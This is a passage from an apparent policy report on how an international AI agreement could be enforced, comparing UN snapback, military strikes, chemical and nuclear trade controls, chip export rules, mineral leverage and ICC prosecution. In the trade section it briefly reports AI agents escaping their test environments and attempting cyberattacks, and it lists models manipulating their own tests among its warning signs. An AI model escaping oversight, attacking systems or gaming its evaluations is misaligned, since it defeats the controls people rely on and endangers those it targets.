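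Iran fits the pattern because it had lived under American sanctions for decades before 2006, so the UN measures were less of a new threat. They did not stop the programme, but together with heavier national sanctions they gave other governments something they could offer to lift in exchange for limits. The resulting agreement was useful, though it took nearly nine years to reach and the United States left it less than three years later.

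### Military force as a substitute

If the Council will not act, a powerful state may bomb the facilities instead. Supporters of using force can point out that it is fast and does not need Russian consent. In June 2025, bombing put Iran's known enrichment plants out of action in under two weeks, which UN sanctions had not done in the previous 19 years.

But force is not enforcement in the legal sense. The UN Charter allows it in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council authorised neither war against Iran, and nothing in the IAEA's Statute allows members to bomb a country after a finding of non-compliance. Such a finding also leaves open whether the government has decided to build a weapon, which is the question that matters most to an attacker. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, observes that inspectors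 can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can establish such a decision. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had made one.

How well military strikes have worked has depended on what they had to destroy. In 2007, Israel bombed one unfinished reactor with no stock of bomb material at Dair Alzour in Syria, and the raid ended that project. Israel also destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme in earnest, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War.

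The attackers could destroy known buildings in Iran, but enriched uranium can be moved by truck. The strikes reduced Iran's capacity to enrich more uranium, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown where the existing material went. A government planning another strike now has less information than it had before the first. Iraq in 1991 is the main case where war increased inspectors' knowledge, because the ceasefire forced Iraq to admit them. Nobody has imposed such terms on Iran.

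An attack on data centres could have the same flaw. Bombs would destroy the chips, which take years to replace in large numbers, but the owner of a finished model could already have copied its weights to another country. Force might therefore stop a training run but not the use of a finished model. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would also mean war between nuclear powers.

### Which AI breaches the Council could reach

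The Security Council cannot impose penalties on the United States, China, Britain, France or Russia, because each can veto them. It could also do little about a breach in a country that one of the five protects, such as an ally that hosts large data centres for American companies.

That leaves breaches by states without a protector, and by companies or groups whose activities alarm all five permanent members. A hidden cluster in an isolated country would be one example. The Council can also put private firms and individuals on a sanctions list, which obliges every government to freeze their assets. In 2004 it unanimously required all states to pass laws to stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for stolen model weights or for AI systems built to design pathogens, since the great powers' interests largely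 coincide on both.

If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit their own most advanced AI systems, each would want assurance that third countries could not overtake them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Security Council would then be a reasonable place to enforce the limit on other countries. It would still not protect the United States or China from violations by the other, and other governments would notice that those two were exempt from its penalties.

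Speed is a separate difficulty. Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, notes that the 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at around a year, which left time to negotiate in a crisis. Brundage thinks an important change in AI could conceivably take hours or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities may need months.

Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days and inspectors detect it on day 30. A procedure like the one for Iran, with 35 days of dispute settlement followed by 30 days in the Council, would restore sanctions on day 95, five days after the run ended. Without the dispute settlement stage, sanctions would return on day 60, but they would have no effect until governments implemented them.

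### Writing snapback into an AI agreement

The Council could adopt a snapback clause for AI, as it did for Iran in 2015. But snapback restores old penalties, and the Council had six earlier resolutions on Iran that it could restore. No such resolutions exist for AI, so the Council would have to draft sanctions in advance, suspend them from the first day, and agree that they take effect unless it votes to keep them suspended.

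Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 because it applied to Iran. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to accept it for themselves. If China accused the United States of a breach, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions suspended. China could veto that resolution, which would bring the sanctions back, and the United States could not use its veto to stop them. Each country would be giving the other the power to impose UN sanctions on it at will, and I would be surprised if either agreed.

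Drafters could make the clause less dangerous by requiring evidence. In Iran's case, one participant's belief that there was a breach was enough. An AI clause could instead require a finding by an expert body, or an accusation by several states from different alliances. This would protect the parties against a malicious accusation, but every added condition would give the accused another opportunity to obstruct the process.

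A milder kind of snapback lets one side suspend its own obligations when the other breaks the agreement. Under the 2015 deal, Iran claimed the right to stop observing its limits once the sanctions returned, and it used this claim to justify its gradual breaches after 2018. The United States and China could more easily agree on such a rule, because neither would have to submit to the other's sanctions. But if one country carried out a forbidden training run, the rule would allow the other to carry out one too, and a treaty against dangerous AI is meant to prevent such runs.

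The idea is most practical for monitoring bodies. The vetoes of 2017, 2024 and 2026 all ended investigations or expert panels that needed renewal. An AI agreement could let its inspectors and experts continue until members vote to stop them, and let an independent official appoint them if governments cannot agree within a fixed time. The agreement should also state whether a party that leaves can still trigger a penalty, and avoid an expiry date like the one that forced the Europeans to act by October 2025. Both great powers might accept permanent monitors more readily than automatic sanctions, since reports would harm them less. Any penalty against either would then have to come from governments acting outside the Council.

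## Using trade and supply as the penalty

If a treaty violator depends on goods from a few countries, those countries can cut it off through their own export licences without a Security Council vote, which a permanent member could veto. States have built such penalties into agreements on chemicals, reactors, refrigerants and banking. These penalties have led many countries to join the agreements, but have done less to change the behaviour of governments determined to break them.

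### Selling chemicals only to members

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW officials, describe in *Chemical Weapons Convention* how the trade rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals.

| List | Examples | Sales to countries outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Banned; even members may trade only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research, and must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead |
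| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in textile dyeing | Banned since 29 April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies peaceful use and names the end users |

A country incurs this trade penalty by staying outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, bars members from selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members or buying from them, so companies on both sides lose business.

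In early 1997 the treaty's trade restrictions on non-members worried American chemical companies, because it was about to take effect and the United States had not ratified it. Their trade association, which wanted ratification, estimated that staying out would put $500–600 million of trade a year at risk, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry, business support CWC*. FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC* pointed out that restrictions meant to pressure rogue states would hit American firms. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April, five days before it took effect. The trade clause had given a powerful industry a reason to press its own government to join, though the administration also had military reasons for joining.

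According to Feakes's *Getting Down to the Hard Cases*, membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention grew from 87 states in 1997 to 183 in 2008. It has since reached 193. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade rules with some of this growth, though they do not separate the effect from other causes. Zanders argues that Article XI, which promises open trade in chemicals for peaceful use, may be the only reason to join for many developing countries that face few security threats, but is irrelevant to some other governments. Four countries remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. Egypt links its refusal to Israel's nuclear weapons, and access to chemicals for making dyes is unlikely to change its position.

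The automatic ban applies only to countries outside the treaty, so it doesn't punish members that violate it. When Syria joined in 2013, it gained the right to buy Schedule 2 chemicals, and it kept that right while its air force dropped chlorine and sarin. Members are supposed to stop suspicious sales individually, but the Conference did not recommend joint trade restrictions on Syria until November 2023, more than six years after the attacks on Ltamenah. Assad fell a year later for unrelated reasons, so the case doesn't show whether such restrictions work.

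The ban also depends on national law. By the end of July 2025, 130 members had passed all the basic legislation, 36 had passed some of it and 27 had passed none, according to OPCW (2025). The OPCW compares what each exporter declares with what the importer declares, and writes to both governments when the figures differ. Many of these differences have innocent causes, such as clerical errors or cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January. A register of AI chip sales would produce similar mismatches, although serial numbers would make them easier to resolve.

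### Conditions for buying a reactor

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including the United States, Russia and China. The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export licences.

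Since 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group has required buyers other than the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, including material they produced themselves. In 2005 the group added a procedure for members to suspend supplies to a country that the IAEA finds in non-compliance. This is probably the closest existing model for AI, because an independent body makes the finding and suppliers apply the penalty without going through the Security Council. Suspension deprives the buyer of fuel and reactors, but it also costs the supplier a sale worth billions of dollars, which tempts it to make exceptions.

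After 34 years of supply restrictions, India accepted inspections of part of its nuclear programme but kept its weapons. It had refused to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and it tested bombs again in 1998. But it had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half capacity. That year the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the 1992 condition, and India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards. China later sold more reactors to Pakistan, which does not meet the condition either. China argued that an agreement it had made before joining the group covered the sales.

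Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their weapons-related programmes and joined the NPT in the 1990s. Restrictions on nuclear imports gave them one reason to do so, but all three had also recently changed their form of government or were about to. Smuggling is the clearest example of these restrictions failing. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan acquired centrifuge parts from European companies, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

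### Refrigerants and bank transfers

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, unless the non-member could show it was keeping to the limits. Manufacturers in non-member countries bore most of the cost. By 2009 every country had joined. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits the trade ban with much of this, because each new member shrank the market open to the countries that stayed out. Members also set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Chemical companies had substitutes for CFCs to sell, whereas a country that gives up the most advanced AI has no comparable substitute to buy.

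Members also applied the Protocol to a great power that missed its deadline. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not end production on time. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, Western governments paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000. The trade limits and the funding worked together on a government that was more unable than unwilling to comply.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty either. Teams from other countries assess each country's laws and practice, and if the weaknesses are serious, the FATF puts the country on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan. It keeps a blacklist for the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran. Banks elsewhere check transfers to listed countries more closely or refuse them,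 and this hurts local companies and families who receive money from abroad.

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that being put on the FATF's grey list reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list from 2018 and had to complete 34 tasks to leave. In February 2020, days before a FATF meeting, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, for financing terrorism. Blacklisting has achieved much less with North Korea and Iran, which American sanctions had already cut off from most banks.

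### Where the chip supply chain narrows

Advanced AI chips pass through several stages that only a few companies can perform.

| Stage | Leading suppliers | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML, the only commercial maker | Netherlands |
| Other advanced chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
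| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by AMD, Google and others | United States |
| Manufacture of the processors | TSMC, for most of them | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

The Chemical Weapons Convention needed nearly every country to join before its trade ban could hurt countries outside it, whereas five governments could impose a serious chip shortage on almost anyone. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using chokepoints in the chip supply to stop dangerous training runs, through export controls, production limits, a worldwide chip register and identity checks on buyers.

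The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In August it let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it approved sales of the more capable H200 (Bauerle Danzman 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*).

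In November 2026 the United States tightened its chip export controls again. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which the controls on physical shipments did not stop. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides China-based companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States.

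A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one fortieth of the 10²⁶ in the earlier example of a compute cap. The rule is strict enough to catch a forbidden training run if the exporter knows who the customers are.

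### How long China will need foreign chips

China can make AI chips, but not enough of the best ones. In Covington's *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026), Alan Estevez, who ran US export controls under President Biden, says Chinese chipmaking is "a couple of generations" behind, mainly because of restrictions on tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype chipmaking machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, but that it had not yet produced working chips.

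Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms, counting what those firms rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, it stops unlicensed rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows quickly | Gap in 2030 if it grows slowly |
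|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

The choice between the two policies makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030, under strict enforcement, Chinese firms could have about 6 to 20 per cent as much compute as the United States, depending mostly on China's own factories. The penalty in an AI agreement that relied on chip supply would therefore be strongest in the first few years.

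Controls may also shorten that period. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says the 2022 restrictions "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. But Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the drive began long before the restrictions, and that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's were available. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that a Chinese regulator told companies not to buy from Nvidia. China seems likely to pursue self-sufficiency whether or not the United States restricts chip sales, so selling it more chips would not keep it dependent for long.

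### Cutting off chips that have already arrived

A nuclear reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, but an AI chip runs for years without its maker's help. Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips and buys 500,000 more each year. If suppliers stop selling to it, its stock grows more slowly, but it can still use 100,000 of its existing chips on a forbidden model for 90 days. The penalty would affect the country's next generation of models but would not stop the current breach.

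Al Ramiah and colleagues list offline licensing as a possible remedy. A chip would stop working after a set amount of computation unless its owner entered a new licence code, which suppliers could withhold after a breach. They concede that not all hardware mechanisms are ready for use. Buyers may not accept them either. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked or shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. A treaty would probably have to split control of the codes between the two countries or give it to a body that both trusted.

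For third countries, conditional supply looks more practical. In May 2025, while the US government was considering a replacement for the diffusion rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping a system of country tiers and using chips as leverage. Under an AI agreement, a government that accepted inspections of its large data centres would get chips under a general licence, and one that refused would get none. Most countries have no domestic producer to turn to. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets a similar condition. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, warns that restriction without an approved alternative pushes users towards smugglers and unsupervised providers. Access to monitored cloud computing would be one such alternative.

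### Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttled trade

In autumn 2026, after AI agents at leading companies had escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development. In October, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China would not agree to a deal to slow the most advanced AI if it left China permanently in second place. They concluded that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal.

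A simple example shows why the threat and the terms have to go together. Suppose Beijing values its options as follows.

| Outcome | Value to Beijing |
|---|---|
| No deal, and trade continues | 5 |
| A deal that lets China catch up | 4 |
| No deal, and the United States throttles trade | 3 |
| A deal that keeps China second | 2 |

Without a threat, Beijing prefers racing, which is worth 5 to it, to the deal that lets it catch up, which is worth 4. If it expects the United States to throttle trade, racing is worth only 3, so it accepts that deal but still rejects the one that keeps it second. With these values, threatening trade alone would not secure American primacy, though a harsher penalty might.

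The same threat could then help enforce the deal, since China would lose the trade if it cheated. But this works only if China has trade to lose, and a government that already denies it every chip it can has no chip sales left to cut off. It can only offer to resume them. Many Americans who favour strict controls want them in force now, because they think the United States can safely slow down only if China slows too. To use Goldstein and Salib's approach with chips, the United States would have to sell China more of them as long as China complied, and accept a smaller lead.

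Beijing would also have to believe that it would get chips if it complied. It saw Washington restore sanctions on Iran while Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal, and it has seen American chip policy reverse more than once. According to *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* (Wang, 2026), the November 2026 rule gives the US Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. That discretion is useful in ordinary trade bargaining, but in an AI agreement it would make supply depend less on compliance. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance which finding would stop chip supply and what would restore it.

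### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the FATF's risk group. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) starts, like Goldstein and Salib, from the problem that neither country will slow down if it believes the other is secretly continuing. Wagman proposes that they set aside their disagreements on privacy, censorship and military use, and agree only on the catastrophes both want to avoid.

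The parties would agree in advance on warning signs instead of negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Wagman's examples include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual increases in compute. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, each side would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it.

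A limit that applies only once there are signs that safeguards have fallen behind is easier to accept than a permanent one, because neither country gives up anything until then. But it postpones the hardest dispute, which is whether safeguards have fallen behind. The two governments would have to settle that in the middle of a race, and the one in the lead would have the most reason to deny it. Numerical triggers would help. A compute trigger would be the easiest to set, because chip sellers' records give an independent figure, while outsiders would need access to a company to learn how much of its research is done by AI.

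Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks instead that cheating be detectable and costly enough for compliance to make sense. One can write this as an inequality. If *G* is what a government gains by cheating, *p* the chance that others detect it and *L* the loss from the penalty, cheating does not pay when

*p* × *L* > *G*

If a government would gain 10 by cheating and lose 30 by being cut off from chips, the chance of detection has to exceed one in three to deter it. If smuggled and domestically made chips replace half the lost supply, the loss falls to 15 and the chance of detection has to exceed two in three, so a weaker penalty requires better inspectors. The calculation assumes that the penalty comes in time to matter and that the gain is limited. A government that expected the first self-improving AI to give it a decisive and lasting advantage might accept almost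 any loss of trade.

### How much smuggling weakens the penalty

Smuggling has so far given Chinese firms less compute than legal rental. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 Chinese firms would get nearly a third of their advanced compute from overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Large data centres are hard to hide and their owners want to keep buying chips, so suppliers have a good chance of closing the rental gap.

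But even a small share can matter. Gomes describes a network that used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, or seven times the new rule's threshold. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* notes that documented smuggling profits far exceed the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces the controls. It recommends chips that can confirm their location.

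More money would not solve the problem if officials held back from enforcement. The agency was investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium Group, the agency paused the investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, after the case had become a public scandal. An international secretariat with its own access to sales records could at least expose such delays.

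### Minerals and the supplier that breaks the rules

China can retaliate against a chip embargo by restricting exports of critical minerals. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment, and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and some other critical minerals to the United States in retaliation for chip controls, then suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce. The Straits Times reports that Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war. Export Compliance Daily's *US seems hesitant to control chip equipment to avoid hurting China talks* (2025) reports that the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said in late July 2025 that the administration was already hesitating over new controls for fear of retaliation.

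When the United States closed the rental loophole in November 2026, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban rather than retaliate at once. But Zhao Minghao, a Chinese scholar, said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. American threats to cut off chips are therefore credible only if losing Chinese minerals would hurt the United States less than the breach does.

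The same minerals could matter if the United States broke the agreement. American companies lead in AI, so a secret training run in an American data centre is at least as plausible as one in China. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory stop supplying machines, processors and memory. But they all depend on American military support, and the United States claims the right to control chips made abroad with its technology. The FATF shows that such groups can be lenient with their strongest member. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating on recording who really owns companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list.

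That leaves Chinese minerals as the main supply penalty available against the United States. An agreement could state that the United States would stop exporting chips to China if China were found in violation, and that China would stop exporting gallium and rare earths to the United States if the finding went the other way. Each country could act without the Security Council, and each would have something to lose. The penalties would be uneven, because a minerals ban would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers long before it slowed an AI laboratory. Both countries also use these exports as leverage over tariffs and other disputes, so either might suspect that an accusation about AI was really about trade.

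Both governments are also working to escape this dependence. Washington has gathered friendly countries in a supply-chain group called Pax Silica. *Can the US and its allies break China's grip on rare earths* (Seth, 2026) reports that a senior American official said cutting dependence on China would take a strategy for the whole supply chain. China is building its own chip industry to reduce its dependence on the United States. Each has sound reasons to want independence from a rival, but the more they succeed, the less either could use trade to hold the other to an agreement on AI.

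## Prosecuting individuals and reaching companies

Cutting off a country's chips or minerals hurts everyone who lives or does business there. A criminal court can punish just the people responsible, who can't pass a prison sentence on to taxpayers or shareholders. Of the three bodies, only the ICC has this power, and it has no jurisdiction over companies. It has convicted ten people of war crimes or crimes against humanity, and 33 suspects remain at large.

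### From jurisdiction to trial

The ICC can prosecute crimes committed on a member's territory or by a member's citizens elsewhere. A country outside the court can accept its jurisdiction by making a declaration. The UN Security Council can refer a situation in any country to the court, which is how the court came to investigate Sudan and Libya.

The case against Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, went through every step. Prosecutors allege that he is responsible for murders during a campaign against drugs.

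| Step | Who decides | Test | Date in Duterte's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | Prosecutor | None | February 2018 |
| Investigation | Pre-trial judges | A reasonable basis to proceed | September 2021 |
| Dispute over national proceedings | Pre-trial and appeals judges | Whether the country is genuinely investigating | November 2021 to July 2023 |
| Warrant | Pre-trial judges | Reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime | 7 March 2025 |
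| Arrest | A national government | The national court checks the suspect's identity and rights | 11 March 2025 |
| Confirmation of charges | Pre-trial judges | Substantial grounds to believe | 23 April 2026 |
| Trial | Three trial judges | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | From 30 November 2026 |

Duterte pleaded not guilty on the opening day, and the trial should continue into 2027, according to Xinhua's *Former Philippine President Duterte pleads not guilty at ICC trial* (2026). The charges cover 84 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors say are a sample of a far higher toll. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses, according to ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026).

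The principle of complementarity determines whether the ICC can take a case or must leave it to national courts. Judges ask whether a state is investigating or prosecuting the same person for substantially the same conduct. If no state is, the ICC may go ahead, however good the country's courts are. If one is, the case stays with that state unless it is shielding the suspect, delaying without good reason, or unable to hold a trial. In 2013 the judges left Libya's former spy chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, to the Libyan courts. They kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the former ruler's son, at the ICC, partly because a militia held him and the government could not get him transferred.

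The test favours states with working legal systems. In December 2020 the Prosecutor closed an examination of British soldiers' treatment of detainees in Iraq, despite finding a reasonable basis to believe that some of the soldiers had committed war crimes. British investigators had reviewed thousands of allegations, none of which led to a prosecution. The Prosecutor still could not conclude that Britain was unwilling to investigate genuinely.

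A state can also use complementarity to gain time. The International Criminal Court's *Warrant of arrest for Haibatullah Akhundzada* (2026) gives the history of the case against the Taliban's leader. The Prosecutor asked to open an investigation in Afghanistan in November 2017. The judges refused in April 2019, and the appeals judges overruled them in March 2020. The Afghan government then asked to handle the matter itself, and the Prosecutor suspended work. The Taliban had overthrown that government by the time the judges let the investigation resume in October 2022. The warrant followed in July 2025, more than seven and a half years after the Prosecutor first asked to investigate.

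### Where the cases stand

The court has publicly issued more than 60 arrest warrants and nine summonses, according to the University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court*. The *International Criminal Court case tracker* listed 77 defendants on 12 November 2026. It counts the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba twice, because judges acquitted him of war crimes but convicted him of corrupting witnesses.

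| Outcome | Defendants |
|---|---|
| At large, including some who may be dead or in national custody | 33 |
| In custody, on trial or awaiting trial | 2 |
| Convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity | 10 |
| Convicted of interfering with witnesses | 5 |
| Acquitted | 4 |
| Judges dismissed the charges or ruled the case inadmissible | 8 |
| Prosecutors' charges withdrawn | 5 |
| Died before the case ended | 10 |

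The two people in custody without a verdict are Duterte and Khaled El Hishri, a former official at a Libyan prison. Seven of the ten people convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity are still serving a sentence, appealing or awaiting sentence.

Fourteen people have had a verdict on charges of that kind, and the judges convicted ten of them. The court can clearly decide cases that get that far, and it is willing to acquit. Its main difficulty is getting suspects into custody, and this has grown. The International Criminal Court's *The Court Today* (2024) counted 20 people at large in June 2024, and the tracker counted 33 in November 2026. Many of the newer suspects hold power, including President Vladimir Putin of Russia, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel, and Akhundzada. Völkerrechtsblog's *High-Profile Targets, Empty Courtrooms?* (2026) notes that in early 2025 the court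 faced the prospect of having no future trials, for the first time in its history.

ICC judges can confirm charges without the suspect present. In November 2025 they did so for the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony, 20 years after issuing the warrant, but his trial can't begin until he is in custody.

### What members owe the court

Part 9 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) requires states parties to arrest and surrender suspects at the court's request. They must also help to find evidence, question witnesses, carry out searches and freeze assets, and their national law must have procedures for all of this. States outside the court have no duty under the treaty to cooperate unless they agree to, but the Security Council can impose one on a particular country, as it did on Sudan.

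If a member refuses a request, the judges can make a formal finding of non-compliance and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, or to the Security Council if the Council had sent the situation to the court. The Statute does not give the Assembly any penalty to impose. A member loses its vote if it falls two years behind on its contributions, but not if it fails to arrest a visiting president wanted by the court.

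Governments that refuse to arrest a leader for the ICC usually plead immunity. Article 27 of the Statute removes the immunity of heads of state before the court. But Article 98 bars the court from asking a member to violate the immunity of another country's officials, and a country that never joined has not given up that immunity by treaty. The appeals judges rejected this defence in May 2019, in a case about Jordan. They held that heads of state have no immunity before an international court under customary law, so a member that arrests one for the ICC does not violate any immunity. Some governments and scholars still dispute the ruling, especially for leaders of countries outside the court.

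### Three leaders who were free to travel

While Omar al-Bashir was president of Sudan, the ICC issued two warrants for his arrest, one in 2009 and another in 2010 for genocide in Darfur. He later visited Chad, Kenya, Djibouti, Malawi, Uganda, South Africa and Jordan, all ICC members. The judges found that several of these countries had failed in their duty to arrest him and referred some to the Security Council, which took no action.

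In June 2015 a judge in Pretoria ordered the South African government to keep al-Bashir in the country, but his plane left from a military airbase while the court was still hearing the case. ICC judges ruled in July 2017 that South Africa had broken its duty to arrest him. They did not refer the country to any other body, partly because they doubted that a referral would achieve anything. The Sudanese army overthrew al-Bashir in 2019, but Sudan has still not handed him over to the ICC.

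The ICC has sought Putin's arrest since March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children. In September 2024 Mongolia, a member that buys nearly all its fuel from Russia, received him with a guard of honour. The judges rejected Mongolia's argument that Putin had immunity, found it in breach that October and referred it to the Assembly. The referral does not seem to have worried other hosts much. Akane (2026), the court's President, reports in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* that in March 2026 the judges made another finding over a Putin visit. She does not name the country, but it was almost certainly Tajikistan, a member that Putin had visited in October 2025.

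Netanyahu, wanted by the ICC since November 2024 over the war in Gaza, visited Hungary in April 2025. Hungary did not arrest him, and on the day he arrived it announced that it would leave the court, a decision it has since revoked. It argued that it had never properly written the Rome Statute into Hungarian law. In July 2025 the judges found Hungary in breach of its duty to arrest him, because a state can't use gaps in its own law to escape a treaty, and referred the finding to the Assembly of States Parties.

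In December 2025 the Assembly held its first plenary meeting devoted to non-cooperation, and Hungary's conduct was one of the subjects, according to *ICC Asserts Independence at Hague Assembly as Members Confront US Sanctions*, from the news aggregator Particle News. Members could criticise Hungary and Mongolia there, but they could not punish either.

Even strong supporters of the ICC sometimes refuse to hand over suspects. Italian police arrested Osama Njeem, a Libyan commander accused of torture and murder, in January 2025. Two days later an Italian court released him on procedural grounds, and the government flew him to Tripoli on a state aircraft. Italy relies on Libya to hold back migrants. In October 2025, ICC judges ruled that Italy had failed in its duty to cooperate with the court.

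The warrants still have some effect. Putin addressed an August 2023 summit in Johannesburg by video instead of attending, because South Africa's courts would have pressed its government to arrest him. Having to avoid such trips is a real inconvenience for a head of state, but a much lighter penalty than the prison sentence the Statute's drafters had in mind.

### Why Manila handed Duterte over

The Philippines left the ICC in 2019, after the Prosecutor began examining the drug-war killings. The court kept its jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member. But the country was no longer a member when it arrested Duterte, and lawyers disagree about how much of its duty to cooperate remained.

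Politics seems to have mattered more than that duty. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said for years that his government would not help the court. He had won the 2022 election in alliance with Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice-president, but the alliance collapsed in 2024. That November she said publicly that she had arranged for someone to kill Marcos if she were killed, and in February 2025 the lower house impeached her. The following month, Marcos's government arrested her father.

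A 2009 Philippine law also helped, because it allows the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court. The ICC kept its warrant secret, so Duterte flew home from Hong Kong on 11 March 2025, and police were waiting at the airport. They put him on a plane to the Netherlands the same day, before the Philippine Supreme Court could rule on a petition to stop them. He was in ICC custody by the next day (Parliamentarians for Global Action, *Key ICC Developments H1 2025*).

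The same law has not yet resulted in the arrest of Ronald dela Rosa, the police chief who led the campaign and later became a senator. The ICC issued a warrant for him in November 2025 and made it public in May 2026, but he remains at large.

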